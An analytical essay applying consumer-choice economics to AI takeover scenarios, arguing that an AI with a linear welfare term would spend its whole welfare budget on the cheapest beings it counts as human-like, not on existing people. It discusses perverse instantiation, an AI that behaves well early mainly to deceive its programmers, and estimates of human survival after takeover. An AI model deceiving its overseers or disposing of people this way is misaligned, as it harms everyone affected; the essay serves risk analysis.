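# Linear welfare terms in an AI's utility function: why the cheapest human-like beings would get the whole budget

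## What the argument says and the economics behind it

Consumer theory, a branch of economics, predicts what a shopper with limited money will buy. It also bears on whether people alive today would benefit if a very powerful AI cared slightly about human welfare.

An AI that controlled the sun's whole energy output could keep eight billion people in comfort on a minute fraction of it. But according to the argument about linear welfare terms, a faint concern for people might not lead the AI to do this, even if it set that fraction aside. On certain assumptions, it would spend the whole fraction on other beings that its goals count as human-like and that take far less energy to create and keep than people do.

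An AI's *utility function* gives every outcome a number, and the AI picks the feasible outcome with the highest number. The *welfare term* is the part of that function that rises with the welfare of humans or human-like beings. Here, an AI "cares" about those beings if its utility function has a welfare term, which implies nothing about feelings. It cares slightly if it has such a term but uses most of its resources for something else.

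The argument has five premises:

1. The AI's utility function contains a welfare term.
2. The welfare term is *linear*: it adds welfare up with constant weights, so that the millionth unit counts as much as the first.
3. The AI spends something on the term. Out of its *total budget* (B), which is all the energy, matter and computation it can allocate, it devotes a *welfare budget* (m) to welfare.
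4. Resource costs are proportional to numbers. If one being of some kind uses c units of resource, a thousand of them use 1,000 × c.
5. Some other beings that the AI could create, and that the welfare term counts, give more welfare per unit of resource than *existing people*, the particular humans alive when the AI makes its allocation.

The conclusion is that the AI spends the entire welfare budget on whichever beings produce the most welfare per unit of resource, and existing people get none of it.

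The five premises together imply the conclusion, so any dispute has to be about the premises. (The general proof comes later, along with the calculation of what the welfare budget buys.) Whether the welfare term is linear depends on how the AI's goals happened to turn out. The fifth premise depends partly on engineering and partly on how broad the AI's notion of a human-like being is. The *minimal being* is the simplest and least resource-intensive thing that the welfare term still counts as a human-like being with welfare. The broader the AI's notion, the fewer resources the minimal being needs.

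The conclusion also applies only to the welfare budget. People might survive for some other reason, such as being useful to the AI. But the welfare term would give the AI no reason to keep them, and the land, energy and matter they use could go to something it values more.

### Choosing with a budget

Oregon State University's *Consumer Choice*, an open textbook chapter, describes a shopper who chooses the affordable bundle of goods that gives the most utility. Income and prices determine which bundles are affordable, and the utility function ranks them. Since more is better, the shopper spends all of their income.

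The textbook's simplest case is a buyer who likes Coke and Pepsi equally well and finds Coke at $1 and Pepsi at $1.50. That buyer never buys a Pepsi. A small change makes the example more useful. Take a shopper with $30 who actually prefers Pepsi a little, and for whom one can of Pepsi is always worth 1.2 cans of Coke. With x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi, her utility is

U = x + 1.2y

The numbers 1 and 1.2 are the *weights* and also the *marginal utilities*, meaning the extra utility from one more can. To decide what to buy, she has to divide each marginal utility by the price. A dollar spent on Coke brings 1 unit of utility, and a dollar spent on Pepsi brings 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. So although she likes Pepsi better, every dollar she moves from Pepsi to Coke gains her 0.2. Because the weights are constant, this gain is the same for every dollar, so she moves all her Pepsi money to Coke and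 buys 30 Cokes.

If the price of Pepsi falls by 25 cents to $1.25, a dollar of Pepsi brings 0.96, which is less than the 1 from a dollar of Coke, so she still buys 30 Cokes. At $1.20 the two brands tie, and any mixture is equally good. At $1.15 a dollar of Pepsi brings about 1.04, and she spends the whole $30 on Pepsi.

Few people shop like that over a whole month's drinks, because they get tired of things. Economists call a utility function *concave* when each further unit adds less than the one before (diminishing returns). Suppose a second shopper has the same $30 and the same taste for Pepsi, but her utility rises with the square root of the number of cans:

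U = √x + 1.2√y

Her first Coke adds 1, her second about 0.4 and her thirtieth about 0.09. If she had bought 30 Cokes, she could give up one and a half of them with almost no loss and buy a first Pepsi, which would add 1.2. So she shifts money from Coke to Pepsi until another dollar would add the same amount whichever brand she spent it on. Oregon State calls this the "equal bang for the buck" condition. At the original prices, she ends up with about 15 Cokes and 10 Pepsis.

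| What $30 buys | Utility with constant weights | Utility with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Cokes, no Pepsi | 30 | 5.5 |
| 15 Cokes, 10 Pepsis | 27 | 7.7 |
| No Coke, 20 Pepsis | 24 | 5.4 |

A best choice is an *interior solution* if every good gets some of the budget and a *corner solution* if at least one good gets none. In the most extreme corner solution, one good gets the whole budget. The first shopper ends up at a corner solution and the second at an interior solution, although their incomes, prices and relative weights are identical.

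The word "corner" comes from a diagram with Cokes on one axis and Pepsis on the other. The budget line joins all the baskets that cost exactly $30, from 30 Cokes at one end to 20 Pepsis at the other. An *indifference curve* joins baskets that a shopper finds equally good, and she wants to reach the highest curve that still touches the budget line. With diminishing returns, the curves bow in toward the origin, and the highest reachable one touches the line somewhere in the middle. At that point, the rate at which she is willing to swap Coke for Pepsi equals the rate set by the shop's prices. With constant weights, the indifference curves are straight lines. She will always swap six Cokes for five Pepsis, but at the shop's prices five Pepsis cost as much as seven and a half Cokes. The two rates differ all along the budget line, so the best basket is at one end of it, in a corner of the diagram.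 Goods that a chooser will always swap at the same rate are called *perfect substitutes*.

Macmillan's *figure it out*, a worked exercise for an economics textbook, shows what goes wrong when one looks for a middle point with linear utility. Antonio has $20, burgers cost $5 and a serving of fries costs $2. When his utility is the square root of burgers times fries, the usual calculus works, and he buys 2 burgers and 5 servings of fries. When each burger or serving of fries always adds 0.5 to his utility, the calculus fails. It requires a single value for the utility of one more dollar, but the value is 0.1 if he spends the dollar on burgers and 0.25 if he spends it on fries. These values don't change as he buys more, so they never become equal, and he spends the whole $20 on ten servings of fries.

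The opposite extreme is *perfect complements*, which Oregon State illustrates with hot dogs and buns. A bun without a hot dog adds nothing, so the buyer gets both whatever their prices. An AI's welfare term could also take this form if the welfare of other beings counted only to the extent that existing people also did well. The term would then not be linear, and the second premise would be false.

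### The AI as a shopper

In the AI's case, the $30 becomes the welfare budget m, and the price of a can becomes c, the resources that one being uses. The weight on a brand becomes v, the value of one being in the welfare term. Utility per dollar becomes *welfare per unit of resource*, v/c. The value of c depends on physics and the AI's engineering skill, not on a seller.

An AI could value every existing person above every minimal being and still spend nothing on people, just as the first shopper preferred Pepsi and bought none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI's welfare term values a person a thousand times as much as a minimal being, but a person uses a million times the resources. The resources that support one person would then support a million minimal beings, which together would count for a thousand times as much as the person.

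Making the AI care more doesn't help much either. Doubling every weight in the welfare term doubles v for both people and minimal beings, so their order stays the same. Stronger concern may well enlarge the budget m, but a linear chooser would just buy more of the same thing. This is perhaps the least intuitive part of the argument, since we usually expect human benefactors who care more to give more help to the people already there.

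An AI might treat people well for a long time only because it could not yet build anything cheaper that its welfare term would count. Its conduct would look like steady benevolence until the cost of the alternative fell below the threshold. Similarly, someone who watched the shopper buy Coke every week while Pepsi fell from $1.50 to $1.25 would have had no sign that the shopper would switch to Pepsi if its price fell another ten cents.

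### Early versions of the argument

Several writers have described AIs that satisfy a goal about people without doing people any good. Their arguments differ, and only some involve economics.

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building more intelligent machines that value human happiness as recognised in this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that this scenario requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face.

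Yudkowsky answered in 2008 in *Magical Categories*. He argued that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding which new things belong with the old examples is a different problem. Training pictures labelled "smile" or "not smile" fit a vast number of concepts, only some of which include a molecular smiley-face, and the pictures don't determine which concept the machine will learn. People see at once that the molecular face doesn't count, but only because they already know what they want.

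That argument is about category boundaries. It supports part of the fifth premise by giving a reason to expect that an AI's goals will count things their designers would have excluded. It doesn't involve a budget or compare prices. Yudkowsky mentions ease of production only once, in passing, when he considers a later version of Hibbard's plan in which human agreement helps to define happiness. He imagines the AI mass-producing things that resemble programmers expressing approval of hydrogen atoms, and adds that hydrogen atoms are easy to make. A commenter on the post came closer to the economics, pointing out that for "a utility function linear in smiles", the smiles gained by pleasing the programmers are trivial next to what the AI could produce once it could copy faces. Such an AI would therefore behave well early on mainly to deceive the programmers.

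The closest early match to the full argument is a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, probably from early 2013. The post that started it, *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, is about population ethics, the study of how many and what kinds of beings it is good to create. The post treats it as common knowledge that an AI programmed with conventional utilitarianism would exterminate humanity and replace it with creatures whose preferences are easier to satisfy or, if only pleasure counts, creatures that are easier to make happy. It also considers giving human values extra weight, but notes that if the weight isn't large enough, the AI would still favor happy animals because they take fewer resources to look after.

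One reply gave a numerical example in which a one-gram steel paperclip has a utility of 1 and a one-ton steel sculpture has a utility of a billion. A ton of steel then yields a million units of utility as paperclips or a billion as a sculpture, so an agent with "a simple additive model" makes only sculptures, unless it has less than a ton of metal. This is a corner solution, though the reply doesn't use the term, and it includes the exception for a budget too small to buy one unit of the better good. The commenter meant this as reassurance that the agent can favor something large that takes many resources to make, if its value is high enough. Another participant answered that this works only if one chooses the weights already knowing what resources each option needs, and that if the weights are fixed first, there is a good chance that the simple creatures get the budget.

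Further down the same thread, a critic of the post valued one human at roughly a million mice, and doubted that a mouse takes a million times fewer resources. The reply was that a utilitarian AI would "almost certain[ly]" replace humanity anyway, with creatures that are "simpler and less ambitious". The critic was right to compare the ratio of values with the ratio of resources, but mice are a poor choice for the comparison. An AI free to design its own creatures wouldn't be limited to those that evolved, and would look for the one that needs the fewest resources while still counting in its utility function.

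The best-known account of goals that go wrong in this way is in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a programmer who wants a utility-maximizing agent to promote some human value, such as happiness. Bostrom calls one way of failing "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary from December 2014, describes this as an AI doing what people ask in an unforeseen and destructive way because that is the easiest way to satisfy the request. The summary traces the idea to genies and King Midas, and its first use for AI to *With Folded Hands*, a story from 1947.

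One of Bostrom's examples, which also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, is an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by being helpful and earning money, but later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve this more fully and reliably. Its change of method is like the shopper's sudden switch of brands, except that the trigger is a new option rather than a price cut. The sponsor is still part of the outcome, in however wretched a state, whereas the linear argument leaves existing people out altogether. John Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) shows the role of efficiency in a similar case: if the goal is to make people smile, paralysing their faces is "much more efficient" than the ordinary means.

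Bostrom comes closest to describing the minimal being with "hedonium", his word for matter arranged in the best way for producing pleasure. In a passage that readers have copied into Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, an AI whose final goal is pleasure runs digital minds in states of euphoria and, "to maximize efficiency", leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require. This minimizes the resources used per unit of welfare. Bostrom's AI needs no weights for trading off people against hedonium, because it values only pleasure.

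Each of these AIs wants only smiles, happiness or pleasure, so nobody had to ask how much it would spend on that goal. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss an AI that cares a little about human welfare. Human welfare then competes with everything else the AI wants, and the welfare budget could be large, tiny or zero.

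## Finding how much an AI would spend on human welfare

How much an AI spends on human welfare depends on the shape of its utility function as well as the weight welfare has in it. If that weight is one in a thousand, the AI might spend nothing, a thousandth of its resources, a fixed amount however large its resources grow, or nearly everything.

Suppose an AI has a total budget B and only two goals, human welfare and anything else that uses resources, such as calculating digits of pi. It spends m on welfare and the remaining B − m on pi. Each unit of resource spent on welfare produces r units of welfare, where r is the best rate the AI can find, so m units produce r × m units of welfare. How the AI divides m among different beings is a separate problem. The weight on welfare is e, a small number.

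The AI compares how much utility it would gain by spending one more unit of resources on human welfare or on its other goals, as the shopper did with a dollar of Coke and a dollar of Pepsi.

### Four AIs that care slightly

If both goals are linear, and a unit of resource spent on pi is worth a, then

U = a(B − m) + e·r·m

Moving one unit of the budget from pi to welfare loses a in utility and gains e × r. Both amounts stay the same however much the AI has already moved, so it spends the whole budget on whichever goal yields more utility per unit. This is another corner solution, this time between goals. With a = 1, r = 1 and e = 0.001, welfare gets nothing.

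The AI would spend its whole budget on welfare if a unit of resource produced more than 1,000 units of welfare, and nothing if it produced fewer. The value of e means little on its own, because measuring welfare in smaller units raises r and lowers e, and only their product affects the AI's choice.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a research note on how people might one day spend whole galaxies, gives a similar example with people instead of an AI. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as "consensium", a stand-in for whatever everyone finds valuable. Both preferences are linear, so anyone acting alone spends nothing on consensium.

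Now let both goals have diminishing returns, in the form of logarithms:

U = (1 − e) ln(B − m) + e ln(r·m)

With a logarithm, each doubling adds the same utility, so a unit matters less the more one already has. One more unit of resource adds e/m if it goes to welfare and (1 − e)/(B − m) if it goes to pi. These are equal when m = eB, so a weight of a thousandth does give welfare a thousandth of the budget. The rate r doesn't affect this split, because ln(r·m) = ln r + ln m and ln r stays the same however much the AI spends. If each unit of resource produces more welfare, the AI gets more welfare from the same share of the budget.

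Weight and share match this way only with logarithms. With square roots, U = √(B − m) + e√(r·m), and the AI spends e²r times as much on welfare as on pi. If r = 1 and the weight e is a thousandth, welfare gets about a millionth of the budget.

In a third AI, pi is linear and only welfare has diminishing returns:

U = a(B − m) + e ln(r·m)

Here the AI stops adding to welfare when e/m has fallen to a, at m = e/a. This amount doesn't depend on B, unless B is smaller than e/a, in which case welfare gets all of it. Economists call such a function *quasilinear* because it is linear in one good and curved in the others. Salt is a rough example of a curved good, since few households buy more of it when they get richer.

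Suppose e/a is 800 gigawatts. An AI that ran on 20 terawatts, roughly what humanity uses today, would spend 4% of its budget on welfare. If the AI captured the Sun's whole output, it would still spend 800 gigawatts on welfare, about two quadrillionths of the total.

The last AI has it the other way round, with diminishing returns in pi and a linear welfare term:

U = A ln(B − m) + e·r·m

Let A be the weight on pi. The AI spends up to A/(e·r) on pi and everything beyond that on welfare. With A = 1, r = 1 and e = 0.001, it spends the first 1,000 units on pi. An AI with fewer than 1,000 units therefore spends nothing on welfare, and an AI with a million spends 99.9% of them on it.

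The table uses e = 0.001 throughout and sets a, A and r to 1.

| Utility function | Welfare budget when B = 100 | When B = 10,000 | When B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both goals logarithmic | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Pi linear, welfare logarithmic | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Pi logarithmic, welfare linear | 0 | 9,000 | 999,000 |

Real utility functions could mix linear terms with terms that have diminishing returns. Forethought gives the example of a person with $100 trillion who gets √x utility from spending x dollars on basics such as food and shelter. Each dollar spent on self-simulations adds 0.025, and each dollar spent on consensium adds a much smaller constant amount. The last dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 at $400, so the person spends $400 on basics, the rest on self-simulations and nothing on consensium.

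You can't tell which function an AI has by watching it at one level of wealth. If it spends 10 of its 10,000 units on welfare, any of the last three functions in the table could explain that, given suitable constants. With a budget of a trillion units, though, it would spend a billion on welfare if its utility were logarithmic in both goals, still 10 if it were logarithmic only in welfare, and all but 9,990 if it were logarithmic only in pi.

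Using a logarithm also favors welfare spending. The marginal value of a logarithmic good grows without limit as spending on it approaches zero, so the AI always spends something on it. If we replace ln(r·m) with ln(1 + r·m), the first unit has a finite value, and the quasilinear AI spends e/a − 1/r. With the table's numbers that is negative, so the AI spends nothing. Diminishing returns in welfare limit how much the AI spends on it, but don't guarantee that it spends anything.

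### Where the linearity has to be

An AI whose welfare term is linear throughout would rarely spend only a little on welfare, although the argument about linear welfare terms is usually about an AI that does. If the AI's other goal is also linear, it spends either nothing or everything on welfare. If the other goal is logarithmic, it spends nothing on welfare while it has few resources and almost everything once it has many.

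To get a small, steady welfare budget, one needs something like

U = (1 − e) ln(B − m) + e ln(W)

where W is the welfare of all beings, added up with constant weights. Because of the logarithm around W, the AI won't pour everything into welfare. But the logarithm makes no difference to how the AI trades one being against another. Whatever raises W raises ln(W), so the AI still wants the largest W that m can buy. The second premise therefore needs linearity only inside the welfare term. Beings must be perfect substitutes for one another, while welfare as a whole need not be a perfect substitute for pi.

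A bargain between parts of the AI would have the same effect. Suppose that one part wants only pi and another wants only welfare, that both are linear, and that neither gets anything unless they agree on a split. The *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard model in game theory, picks the split that maximizes the product of what the two parts get, with each factor raised to the power of that part's bargaining strength:

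(B − m)^(1−e) × (r·m)^e

The logarithm of this product is the function with two logarithms, so m = eB again, even though neither part has diminishing returns. Forethought mentions bargaining between "sub-agents" as one explanation of why a person might spend a fixed fraction on shared moral goals.

If an AI's utility function has two linear parts, a compromise between them usually can't do much better than dividing the budget. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that when two linear views each have a very particular best use for resources, a compromise is unlikely to achieve much more by either view's standards than splitting the resources would. There is more to gain from trade when one view is easily satisfied. In Forethought's example, people with common-sense ideas of a good future take the Milky Way, total utilitarians take every other galaxy, and both get nearly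 all they could want.

So the AI in the argument divides its budget among its goals, through diminishing returns or a bargain, but uses constant weights within the welfare goal. That combination is consistent and can be written simply, as with ln(W), but it isn't obviously natural. An AI that divides its budget among goals might also care about existing people in particular as a separate goal, which would get its own share.

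### Two-stage budgeting

Many households first decide how much to spend on food, clothes and holidays, and then think only about food prices in the supermarket. Economists call this *two-stage budgeting*. *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 1975) traces the definition to Robert Strotz, who in 1957 described a consumer dividing income among "budget branches" and then spending each allotment without looking at the others.

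For some households this would lead to mistakes. A family choosing between rubber boots and sandals needs to know whether it has booked Scotland or Spain, so it can't settle the clothes budget by itself. The second stage works only if the rate at which the buyer would swap two goods in a group doesn't depend on anything outside the group. The name for this condition is *weak separability*, and it means that one can write the utility function as

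U = F(f₁(food), f₂(clothes), f₃(holidays))

where F rises with each of its parts. Blackorby and colleagues credit W. M. Gorman with the proof that weak separability is both necessary and sufficient for the second stage to give the right answer.

An AI with a linear welfare term meets this condition if the rest of its utility function depends on welfare only through the total W. The weights alone then determine how many beings of one kind it would swap for one of another, regardless of the number of digits of pi. An AI that valued people as an audience for its digits, and cared more about literate people as the number of digits grew, would fail the condition, like the family with the boots.

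Any well-behaved utility function implies a best amount to spend on each group, but finding it in the first stage could require solving for every purchase at once. A single price for "food" or "welfare" would make this much easier. According to Blackorby and colleagues, such a price index exists if the utility function is weakly separable and preferences within each group are *homothetic*, which means that multiplying all the quantities by the same number never changes which of two bundles the buyer prefers. Preferences with constant weights are homothetic, since doubling the number of every kind of being doubles W.

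These theorems assume curved indifference curves, and a linear welfare term has straight ones, but the linear case is easy to check directly. Spending m on welfare buys at most r·m units of it, so each unit costs 1/r, and the AI only has to choose the m that maximizes F(B − m, r·m). Estimating the welfare budget therefore requires knowing the total budget B, the rate r, and the shape of F.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

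Even a very small welfare budget could be enough for existing people, if the AI spent it on them. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates how much of the Sun's output an AI that had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would give up by letting sunlight reach Earth. Earth's radius R is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun d is about 150 billion metres. The planet blocks an area of πR² on a sphere of area 4πd², so its share of the Sun's output is R²/4d², which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

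Yudkowsky is answering people who think an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares asking an AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Both requests are for the same fraction of the total, and Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to hand over the money.

A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that falls on Earth. This excludes the energy lost in growing food and the energy needed to keep warm. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same figure, but argues that an AI wouldn't spare even 800 gigawatts unless it cared about the result more than about every other thing it could do with that power.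 Most people could easily afford the sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but don't buy it. Leaving a gap in the AI's solar collectors for sunlight to reach Earth would also take some work, since the gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit, and heat from the surrounding panels would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

The supplement is right that an item that needs little energy still has to beat its alternatives, and how hard that is depends on the AI's other goals. If pi is linear, 800 gigawatts produces the same amount of value whether the AI owns one star or a billion, so the value it gives up to keep people alive never shrinks as its budget grows. If pi is logarithmic, the value of the last 800 gigawatts shrinks as the budget grows, and eventually falls below any fixed value that the AI places on keeping people alive. The Arnault comparison doesn't help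 to decide between these, because it concerns a goal that Arnault doesn't have, as Yudkowsky acknowledges when he says Arnault could spend the $77 "if he wanted to".

He also argues that an AI with a messy utility function of a hundred pieces would probably have at least one piece that always did slightly better with more energy, so the AI would never have enough. That is a good reason to expect it to collect all the sunlight, but it could still spend some of that energy on people. The AI with two logarithms never has enough either, and it still spends the share e on welfare. To squeeze welfare out, or hold it to a fixed amount, at least one of the other goals has to be linear or close to it, and one among the hundred would be enough.

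### Kindness as a fraction of resources

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measures an agent's kindness by what fraction of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He estimates that humans would spend more than a millionth, and asks why anyone should be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people would pay more than that for many things, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth.

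Christiano also describes this quantity as the weight an agent gives to kindness compared with its other preferences, and as the fraction of kind agents if the agent is pictured as an economy of smaller ones. For an AI with two logarithmic utility terms, or with parts that bargain, all three measures give the same number. For other AIs they can differ greatly, since the same weight of a thousandth produced shares from zero to 99.9%. "A millionth kind" therefore describes what the AI ends up buying, and unless its shares are fixed, one also has to state how rich it is at the time.

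Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates what fraction of its potential resources an AI would lose by keeping people alive, mostly through delay. Greenblatt thinks looking after people would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which amounts to well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might take about a trillionth.

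Greenblatt estimates a chance of around 85% that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting both its own goals and compensation from others who care. The chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough is around 20%, so the overall chance that the motive exists and is enough is about 70%. A small motive might not be enough because the AI strongly minds a month's delay, because several AIs are racing each other, or because the AI never gets round to its smallest priorities.

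Readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed that an AI which cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. One pointed out that a billionth of everything within reach could be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just eats peaches rather than setting aside 1% of the pantry for apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever the AI turned out to own, and that he didn't count a preference that a spare galaxy would outweigh. The two agree about the economics but disagree about which kind of caring AIs are likely to have. The reader thought that fixed shares suit humans and committees better than AIs trained by trial and error.

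Another reader called fixed shares a human failure to respond to scale, one that would badly damage a superintelligence's general abilities. This seems too strong, because the function with two logarithms is consistent, and an AI could have it and still reason flawlessly about how to get the most from each part of its budget. Greenblatt replied more modestly that an advanced AI's preferences might not be entirely linear, and might be curved in quite inhuman ways.

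The evidence for fixed shares comes mostly from people. Forethought notes that donors who learn that some charities do vastly more good per dollar very rarely move money from their private spending to charity, as one would expect if r didn't affect their decision. But it also gives two reasons to expect linear preferences to matter more in a very rich future. Great wealth soon satisfies preferences with diminishing returns, so any linear ones determine most of the spending. And people with diminishing returns would be less willing to gamble on distant regions of space that others may already occupy, so they might trade away most of their resources to people with linear preferences. The first reason applies equally to an AI, but the second requires several owners who can trade, so it wouldn't apply to a single AI that already had everything.

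People could also get a small budget from an AI whose utility function is linear throughout. A commenter on the Redwood post imagined a utility function in which killing a living human counts as −1, a star in human hands as +10 and a star in the AI's hands as +1,000. Since there are only about eight billion people to save, the AI stops spending on them once they are safe. Minimal beings have no such limit, because the AI can always make more. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing everyone, but it wouldn't give people any stars to use as they liked. The commenter thought there was about a 1% chance that an AI would care in this way.

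## Working out what the welfare budget buys

Once the AI has settled on a welfare budget m, it has to choose which beings to spend it on. With vᵢ and cᵢ as the value and resource use of one being of kind i, the AI chooses the numbers of beings xᵢ that

maximize v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ m, with every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The first constraint keeps spending within the budget. The second prevents the number of people from being negative. Without it, the problem would have no solution, because the AI could always raise the total on paper by "selling" people it didn't have and buying something cheaper with the proceeds.

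This example has four kinds of being and a welfare budget of 1,000,000 units of resource. The numbers are invented, and the next section gives real estimates. Suppose there are 1,000 existing people, and the budget is just enough to support them all.

| Kind of being | Value (v) | Resources (c) | Welfare per unit of resource (v/c) | Number the whole budget buys | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
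| A: existing person living freely | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| B: person in cheap confinement | 8 | 200 | 0.04 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| C: simulated human-like mind | 8 | 20 | 0.4 | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| D: minimal being | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes examples that resemble each of the last three kinds. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* describes an AI that loves symmetry and regards humans as excellent examples of it. Even this AI wouldn't leave people free, because it would get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the clones using few resources, much as factory farms keep hens. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* mentions an AI that digitizes people's brains to save matter, and another that counts all animals as nearly equal and builds a paradise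 for nematodes.

In the table, confinement reduces a person's value by only a fifth. If the AI gave freedom more weight in measuring welfare, B would fall behind A once B's value dropped below 2.

A person needs food, a home and company together, and might get little from any one of them alone. *Budget-constrained Maximization of "Cobb-Douglas with Linear Components" Utility Function* (Lahiri, 2023) handles a similar problem by treating black coffee, coffee with milk and coffee with sugar as separate goods that can replace one another. Each row of the table is likewise a whole way of living, and c includes everything it requires.

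### Why one kind gets everything

Suppose the AI starts by splitting the budget equally between 500 existing people and 500,000 minimal beings, for a total welfare of 5,000 + 500,000 = 505,000. If it stops supporting one person, it loses 10 units of welfare and frees 1,000 units of resources. These support 1,000 more minimal beings, so total welfare rises by 990. Each further swap adds another 990. After 500 swaps, the AI supports a million minimal beings and no people, for a total welfare of 1,000,000.

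The general proof works the same way. Let k be the kind with the highest v/c, and take any allocation that spends some amount s on another kind j with a lower ratio. Moving s from j to k loses s × vⱼ/cⱼ and gains s × vₖ/cₖ, so the total changes by

s × (vₖ/cₖ − vⱼ/cⱼ)

which is positive. Spending leftover resources on k raises the total too. A series of these moves turns any allocation into the one that spends all of m on k, and each move is an improvement, so that allocation is the best. It contains m/cₖ beings and produces m × vₖ/cₖ units of welfare. The best rate r, which the AI needed for setting its welfare budget, is therefore vₖ/cₖ.

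The proof needs v and c to be constant, so that the last swap gains as much as the first. It also needs an unlimited supply of k. If the AI could make only 400,000 minimal beings, it would make all of them and spend the other 600,000 units on 30,000 simulated minds. It would still fund existing people last.

Lahiri gets the same result for any number of goods, because a buyer with linear utility buys only what gives the most utility per dollar. Lahiri doesn't believe that people buy everything this way, since hardly anyone lives on plain rice. The paper therefore proposes a buyer who divides the budget among categories, such as cereals, fruit and clothes, but has linear utility within each, like the AI in the argument.

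### The Kuhn-Tucker conditions

Economists usually solve such problems with the *Kuhn-Tucker conditions*, which hold at a best choice when the constraints are upper or lower limits. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker presented them in 1950, but according to Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, William Karush had established such results in 1939. With ordinary calculus, one looks for the choice that makes the last unit of resource equally productive in every use, which is impossible here, as it was with Antonio's burgers and fries. The Kuhn-Tucker conditions allow a kind of being to be less productive than the others, provided the AI buys none of it.

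They use a number λ for the budget and a number μᵢ for each kind of being:

1. vᵢ − λcᵢ + μᵢ = 0 for every kind
2. λ ≥ 0 and every μᵢ ≥ 0
3. μᵢxᵢ = 0 for every kind
4. λ × (m − total spending) = 0

The allocation must also respect the two original constraints.

λ is the welfare that one more unit of resource would bring. Multiplying it by cᵢ gives the welfare that the AI could get by using one being's resources in the best way. The first condition then makes μᵢ equal to λcᵢ − vᵢ, which is how much welfare the AI loses by including one being of kind i.

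The second condition means that including a being is never better than the best use of the resources it needs. If it were, the AI would have found a better use, and λ would be too low. The third means that the AI includes a being only if doing so is as good as that best use. The fourth means that the AI uses the whole budget unless extra resources would be worthless to it.

The last two conditions are called *complementary slackness*. Lecture notes from UC Santa Cruz explain the idea by imagining that the chooser may break a limit but must pay a fine for each unit of violation. If the best choice stays inside the limit anyway, the fine can be zero.

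In the example, λ is 1, because one more unit of resource supports one more minimal being. That gives μ = 0 for D, 12 for C, 192 for B and 990 for A. None of these is negative, and the only kind the AI buys has a μ of zero, so all the conditions hold. If the AI spent everything on existing people instead, λ would be 0.01, and μ for minimal beings would be 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, which breaks the second condition because it is negative.

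UC3M's lecture notes *Optimization with Inequality Constraints* (2023) work through a smaller case. A buyer has an income of 5 and utility 2x + y, where each unit of x costs 3 and each unit of y costs 1. Assuming that the buyer takes some x gives a multiplier of −1/3 for the constraint y ≥ 0. That multiplier can't be negative, so the buyer takes no x and buys 5 units of y.

In general, the conditions only narrow down the candidates for a best choice. For a linear problem, though, by another theorem in the UC3M notes, any choice that satisfies them is a best choice.

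A theorem in the notes gives the vertices of the set of allocations within the budget. A *vertex* is a point that isn't a mixture of two other points in the set, like the corner of a triangle. With four kinds of being, there are five vertices: buying nothing, or spending the whole budget on A, B, C or D. A linear function always reaches its maximum at some vertex, so the AI can find the best allocation by comparing zero with the four totals in the table's last column, without checking every mixture.

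### Ties and whole beings

If a minimal being were worth exactly 0.4, C and D would tie at 0.4 welfare per unit of resource. The μ of each would be zero, and any mixture of the two would be equally good. Lahiri gives the buyer a second level of preference to break such ties. An AI might likewise have a slight preference for existing people that matters only in a tie. But A would tie with D only if a person's value were exactly 1,000. Because training shapes the values while physics and engineering set the costs, an exact match is very unlikely.

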